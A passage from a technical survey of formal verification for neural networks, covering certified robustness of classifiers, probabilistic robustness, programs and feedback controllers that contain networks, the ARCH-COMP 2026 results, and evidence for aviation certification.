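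Before LipNeXt, keeping large matrices orthogonal during training took a lot of computation. LipNeXt multiplies each matrix by a small rotation at every training step, which keeps it orthogonal. It computes the rotation approximately and corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the training data. To combine information from neighbouring parts of an image, LipNeXt shifts some of the numbers by one position. Hu and colleagues prove that, among filters applied to one channel of an image at a time, only shifts, with or without a change of sign, preserve all distances. They avoid attention, the central operation of transformers, because it is hard to bound. According to Brau and colleagues, most standard layers are Lipschitz, but attention is not.

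The table shows CIFAR-10 results in percent. Lai and colleagues published BRONet in 2025. Unlike the 2021 network, BRONet and LipNeXt were also trained on images from a generative model.

| Network | Parameters | Correct | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leino and colleagues, 2021 | – | 77.0 | 58.4 | – | – |
| BRONet, 2025 | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
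| LipNeXt, 2026 | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

With more than seven times as many parameters, LipNeXt outperforms BRONet by 3.4 percentage points at the smallest radius but only 1.3 at the largest. On ImageNet, which is much harder and has 1,000 categories, a LipNeXt network with two billion parameters labels 57.0% of images correctly and certifies 41.2% at 36/255. BRONet had certified 40.7% with 86 million parameters and extra training images. The gain is clearer at a radius of 1, where LipNeXt certifies 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for the earlier network in the comparison. These networks are far larger than most in the verification competitions, and certifying an image needs no search.

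The Euclidean radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a radius of 36/255 allows all of them to change by only about 0.65/255 each. A radius of 108/255 covers every image within 1.95/255 in the L-infinity distance, so LipNeXt's 55.8% at that radius is roughly comparable with the 66.04% that α,β-CROWN proved for a different network at 2/255. The other network did better against small changes to every pixel, but LipNeXt's certificate also covers much larger changes to a few pixels. Leino and colleagues note that their product bound is loose in the L-infinity distance, the same distance in which the small network lost its factor of 2.

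All these certificates assume exact arithmetic. Murray's attack, described earlier, targeted a certifier that bounds slopes in the same way, so a deployed network would need an extra margin for rounding.

### Robustness for likely inputs

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, doubted that a bound for all inputs was a realistic goal. They argued that local robustness is too weak because it covers only the surroundings of chosen images, and nobody has a principled way to choose them. They also found it too strong, since a single failure at a very unlikely input violates it, even though such a failure matters little if nobody is attacking the network. They considered global robustness of labels stronger still, and most practical networks violate it.

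Their alternative uses a probability distribution D that describes the inputs the network will meet. Draw two inputs x and y from D independently. The network is probabilistically robust if

Pr( d(f(x), f(y)) ≤ K · d(x, y), given that d(x, y) ≤ δ ) ≥ 1 − p,

where p is the failure rate the user accepts. If p is 0 and δ is unlimited, the formula becomes the ordinary Lipschitz property, at least for the inputs that D can produce.

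This definition covers images that nobody selected in advance, but it gives no protection against an attacker, who can look for the unlikely failures. It also describes sensor noise poorly. Two photographs drawn independently are almost never as close as a photograph and a slightly noisy copy of it, so the condition d(x, y) ≤ δ holds only for very unusual pairs.

The 2019 paper proposes checking the property by self-composition. It uses abstract interpretation to enclose all input pairs that might violate the Lipschitz bound, and sampling to estimate their probability. Mangal and colleagues did not implement this algorithm, and the number of regions it must track can grow exponentially with the number of outputs.

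Their later method, PROLIP, avoids both sampling and pairs of program paths. It represents D by a generative network that turns 100 random numbers into an image, and treats this network and the classifier as one program. For a box of random numbers, PROLIP does the following:

1. It uses interval arithmetic to find a box containing every image the generator can produce from those numbers.
2. It computes ranges for the classifier's slopes on that box of images, as in the small example, and derives a Lipschitz constant from them.
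3. It calculates the probability that two independent draws both fall in the original box of random numbers.

In experiments by Mangal and colleagues, the intervals quickly became too wide. For an MNIST classifier, the constant was between 10.7 and 17.5 when each random number could vary by ±0.00001. When each could vary by ±0.001, the constant was 115.4 for all five boxes they tried, because the box of images had grown to cover the classifier's whole input space. For a small CIFAR-10 classifier the constant was about 420,000, and for a larger one it was about 8 × 10¹⁴.

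A complete proof must combine many boxes, and Mangal and colleagues only sketch how to choose them. They acknowledge that their stopping rule is too demanding. It requires the successful boxes to account for at least 1 − p of all pairs, but each box counts only pairs in which both draws fall inside it. If the boxes don't overlap and p is 0.1, the search can succeed only if one box contains at least 90% of the probability and all the images generated from it are within δ of each other. Realistic collections of images are far too varied to meet this condition.

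Mangal and colleagues also argued that a network was unlikely to have a small global Lipschitz constant unless training enforced it, and that learning algorithms were poorly suited to enforcing it. The networks trained since 2021 show that training can enforce a small constant, but on ImageNet the best of them leave more than half of the images uncertified even at the smallest radius.

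## Programs that contain learned components

A proof about a network does not settle how the program around it behaves. The small network f from the earlier sections has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so errors of up to 0.05 in both inputs change its output by at most 0.1. Suppose a program uses that output to control a brake:

```
y := f(x1, x2)
if y > 1 then brake := 100 else brake := 0
```

The input (0.6, −0.49) gives y = 0.98, and the brake stays off. If the second sensor reads −0.51 instead, y is 1.02 and the program brakes fully. A change of 0.04 in the network's output therefore changes the program's output by 100. The bound on the network rules out a change of branch only if the network's output for the exact input is at most 0.9 or greater than 1.1.

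A programmer could remove the jump by setting the brake to 100 · (y − 1), limited to between 0 and 100. This code is 100-Lipschitz in y, so the whole program is 200-Lipschitz, and input errors of 0.05 change the brake by at most 10. Code can also keep a network's faults from affecting the output. If y suddenly rises from 3 to 50, this program brakes fully at both values.

### Errors that return as inputs

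A controller runs in a loop. Its command changes the state of the plant, the physical system it controls, and the new state becomes the controller's next input. Suppose the plant follows the rule x := x + u, and a proof shows that the network's command u is always within 0.1 of −0.5x. The new x is then within 0.1 of half the old one. If x starts between −1 and 1, it lies between −0.6 and 0.6 after one step and between −0.4 and 0.4 after two.

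With the rule x := 1.5x + u, the guarantee for the same network is much weaker. Each step can change x by up to 0.1, so the errors can total as much as 5 over 50 steps.

A crude analysis can also report growth that never happens. In the first plant, x lies between −1 and 1 and u between −0.6 and 0.6. Adding the two intervals gives −1.6 to 1.6, because intervals don't record that u always pulls x back towards 0. After ten steps the calculated range is about −69 to 69, but the true range is about −0.2 to 0.2.

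### Passing sets between two analysers

Christakis, Eniser and colleagues analysed C code and a neural network together in *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks* (2021). Their test program, Racetrack, steers a vehicle across a grid to a goal without hitting obstacles. At each of up to 50 steps, a four-layer network with 64 units in each hidden layer chooses one of nine accelerations. About 400 lines of C carry out the move and check for a crash.

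The analyser Crab tracks the possible values of the C program's variables. When the program calls the network, Crab passes the set of possible inputs to a network analyser, either DeepSymbol or ERAN, the successor to AI2. The network analyser returns a set of possible outputs, and Crab continues its analysis with that set. Without this exchange, Crab had to treat every network output as possible and could not prove that the vehicle avoids a crash.

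The analysis can lose precision when it passes the network's possible outputs to the rest of the program. If the network might choose move 1 or move 7, a single interval covering both also includes the five moves in between. Christakis and colleagues therefore used a representation that can hold several separate intervals. Similarly, they looked up each map cell the vehicle might occupy instead of merging the contents of neighbouring cells.

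Each proof covers every run from one starting cell. The program may ignore the network at any step and set the acceleration to zero, so there can be up to 2⁵⁰ runs. On three maps, the method proved for the vast majority of starting cells that the vehicle always reaches the goal without crashing. The analysis took 12 to 19 minutes per cell on average. The network accounted for 16% to 30% of that time, so most of it was spent analyzing the ordinary code.

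These results come from the mildest noise setting, in which the network is never ignored within three cells of an obstacle. Parts of the ring-shaped track are only five cells wide, so those parts have no noise. When the researchers allowed noise closer to obstacles, they could prove fewer cells safe. They say the noise is meant to make verification harder, not to imitate real driving.

### Training a network inside its program

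If the proof fails, one can retrain the network. Yang and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution*, made the surrounding code part of the training. They illustrate the difficulty with this program, where x lies between −5 and 5:

```
y := NN(x)
if y <= 1 then z := x + 10 else z := x - 5
assert z <= 1
```

The first branch gives a z between 5 and 15, which always violates the assertion, and the second gives a z between −10 and 0, which never does. The program is therefore safe only if the network's output is above 1 for every x. Training usually adjusts a network's weights in the direction that lowers some measure of failure. But the worst possible z is 15, and a slight change to the weights normally leaves it at 15, so training has no direction in which to adjust them.

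Differentiable symbolic execution (DSE) solves this by giving each path a probability. If the network's output lies between −2 and 2, three quarters of that range is at most 1, so the failing path gets a probability of 0.75. On this path z can exceed its limit by 14, so the average loss is 0.75 · 14 = 10.5. Raising both ends of the output range by 0.4 lowers the probability to 0.65 and the loss to 9.1, so training can push the output towards the safe branch. If the network also affects the calculations within a path, training can also make the path itself safer.

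The branch rule in the continuity proofs, which Chaudhuri also co-wrote, would reject this program because its branches give different results at y = 1. DSE allows this discontinuity and trains the network to stay on the safe side of it.

DSE estimates the training loss from 50 sampled paths for each starting region, so a low loss does not prove that the program is safe. All 50 samples would miss a path with a probability of 0.001 about 95% of the time. After training, Yang and Chaudhuri therefore divide the starting states into at least 10,000 boxes and run a sound interval analysis through the code and the network. They report the share of the resulting symbolic paths that are provably safe.

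DSE was tested on four programs: a thermostat, an aircraft avoiding another, two vehicles on a racetrack, and a cart balancing a pole. The first three have loops of 15 to 20 iterations and networks with fewer than 9,000 parameters. With only 200 training examples, DSE reached a provably safe share of about 0.8. Neither training on the data alone nor an extended version of DiffAI, an earlier method that trains networks with interval bounds, produced safe programs for the aircraft, the vehicles or the cart. More data did not help the two vehicles avoid each other, because the training data contained nothing about the other vehicle.

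A share of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the symbolic paths unproved. Some of these may be false alarms caused by loose intervals. Smaller starting boxes would tighten the intervals, but they can make training harder. If every box leads down only one path, each path's probability is 1, and the probabilities again give training no direction.

### Following a controller and its plant

Other tools verify a network together with differential equations for the system it controls. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines such a problem by its starting states, possible perturbations, number of time steps, and the states the system must reach or avoid. Calculating exactly which states the system can reach is generally intractable. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that tools instead compute a set guaranteed to contain every possible next state, then repeat the calculation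 from that set.

CROWN-Reach does this with the linear bounds of α,β-CROWN. It describes the plant by Taylor models, which are polynomials plus an interval that covers the approximation error. Because the network's bounds are also formulas in the state, the tool can combine the two and keep track of how both depend on the state. In the first plant above, the command becomes −0.5x plus an error of at most 0.1. Adding x gives 0.5x plus the same error, so the range shrinks as it should.

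Taylor models could describe the network as well, but this works badly. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) explains that linear Taylor models are often too loose because they approximate each layer without considering the layers after it, and that higher-order ones can require too much computation.

CLSE, the 2012 tool for hand-written controllers, tracked sets of states in much the same way but analyzed each of the controller's few paths separately. A ReLU network with 100 units can have 2¹⁰⁰ activation patterns at every step, so the newer tools merge the patterns into a single set of bounds. The error this introduces enters the plant's state and returns to the network as input.

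The newer tools also handle non-linear plants, which Majumdar and colleagues had left for future work. However, CLSE compared a run with perfect sensors to one with noisy sensors, while the newer tools usually prove that each run stays within safe limits. Such a proof still implies some robustness, because if all runs from a set of starting states end within a region of width 0.3, no two of them can end more than 0.3 apart.

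### Results from the 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition for tools that verify control systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of four tools on 12 systems with neural controllers. The table shows some results for three tools. The fourth, immrax, has results for six problems.

| System | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
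|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping a safe distance | 5 s | proved in 3 s | proved in 3 s | proved in 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 5 s | proved in 33 s | proved in 58 min | no answer |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 1 s | no answer | proved in 67 s | proved in 14 min |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 6 s | proved in 7 min | proved in 2 min | no answer |
| Same robot, robust training | 6 s | proved in 2 s | proved in 22 s | proved in 8 s |
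| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | no answer | no result listed | no answer |

Several systems come in more than one version, so there are 23 problems. At least one tool proved the claim for 14, and at least one refuted it for seven. No tool did either for the other two, the spacecraft and a cart that has to balance a pole.

The cart's controller issues a command every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering ten seconds has to account for 500 commands, each of which can add approximation error. CORA found a proof only after its developers cut the range of each of the four starting values to 40% of its original width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original starting states. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty with the spacecraft to its non-linear speed limit, which depends on the distance to the docking target.

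Training can make a controller faster to verify. CORA verified the robot's robust controller, which was trained on sets of states instead of single states, about 180 times as fast as the other one.

All these networks are small, with at most a thousand units. The verdicts are essentially the same as in 2025, although JuliaReach has become much faster on several problems.

### Proofs with no time limit

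A proof that covers five seconds of driving doesn't apply after that. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, explains that closed-loop verifiers such as NNV and Verisig 2.0 can't extend such proofs indefinitely, because their approximation errors compound.

One way around this is to find a set of states that the system never leaves. In the first plant above, every x between −1 and 1 moves to a value between −0.6 and 0.6. This is inside the original range, so the same argument applies at every later step, and a proof about one step covers all time. Loop invariants work the same way in ordinary program verification. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) uses α,β-CROWN to search for such sets. The tool takes a box of inputs, a candidate set of outputs and a time limit, and returns "true", "false" or "unknown".

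VerSAILLE, which *Vancomycert* also describes, separates the proof about the physical system from the proof about the neural network that controls it. An engineer first uses KeYmaera X, a proof assistant, to prove that certain commands keep the system safe indefinitely. A network verifier then only has to prove that the network always chooses one of those commands. The method has been demonstrated on airborne collision avoidance.

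### When the model of the surroundings is wrong

Zutshi, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2016), in *Symbolic-Numeric Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Software*, point out a weakness of all such proofs. The controller's code goes into the finished product, but the plant model usually only approximates the real surroundings, so the proof does not cover possible events that the model leaves out.

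In VerticalCAS, one of the ARCH-COMP systems, the verification result depends on which acceleration the pilot is assumed to choose. An aircraft is descending towards another 129 to 133 feet below it. A network advises the pilot every second, and the vertical gap must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. For an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that this holds if the pilot always uses the middle permitted acceleration, and refuted it if the pilot always uses the one that brings the aircraft closest together.

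The two accelerations are nearly the same. Suppose the gap starts at 129 feet and the network keeps advising the pilot not to descend. If the pilot pulls up at 0.29 times the acceleration of gravity, the gap shrinks to about 103 feet and then grows again. At 0.25 times, it falls to about 98 feet after three seconds. (The aircraft are then still 22 seconds from meeting, so this breaks the benchmark's rule but isn't yet a near collision.)

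The result can also depend on how often the controller updates its command. In the single pendulum problem, three tools proved the claim for a controller that updates every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously, and under that assumption the same network fails.

Zutshi and colleagues searched for failures instead of trying to prove safety. Their tool executes the controller's code symbolically but only simulates the physical system it controls. They tested it on a thermostat program with a badly written safeguard against rapid switching. The tool took nine seconds to find a case in which the room gets too cold. Running 100,000 random simulations took 20 minutes and found 45 such cases, about one in 2,200.

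A failure found this way can also depend on how the room is modeled. With the heating off, the simulated room cools from 70 °F to the danger limit of 52 °F in about 0.9 seconds. A real room cools far more slowly, so leaving the heater off a few seconds too long would hardly matter.

Another response is to build uncertainty into the model, so that the proof covers every environment within stated limits. The noise in Racetrack does this for the vehicle's movement. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) addresses controllers that don't know the exact state of the system. But wider limits make proofs harder to find, as the Racetrack results show, and somebody still has to justify the limits.

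That is feasible for some assumptions, such as how hard pilots pull up after a warning, which engineers can measure. It is much harder for a car that steers by camera, because the proof would need a description of every image the road could produce. The ARCH-COMP controllers avoid this problem because they receive at most 12 numbers, which the benchmarks assume are exact.

### Evidence for certifying aircraft

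Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, who proposed a closed-loop version of the ACAS Xu benchmark, argue that regulators can't certify such networks for aircraft unless engineers have exhaustively verified that they are safe. Aviation companies are also interested in less direct uses, such as estimating the distance an aircraft needs to brake. *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, a 2025 tutorial at Airbus, applied abstract interpretation to networks that make this estimate.

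The clearest link to certification comes from *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a project by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace. The project used formal methods to check the stability and robustness of a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, and tied this evidence to specific certification objectives in EASA's guidance on machine learning. Maintenance staff use the estimates on the ground, and the network doesn't control the aircraft, so the evidence doesn't depend on a model of how the aircraft flies.
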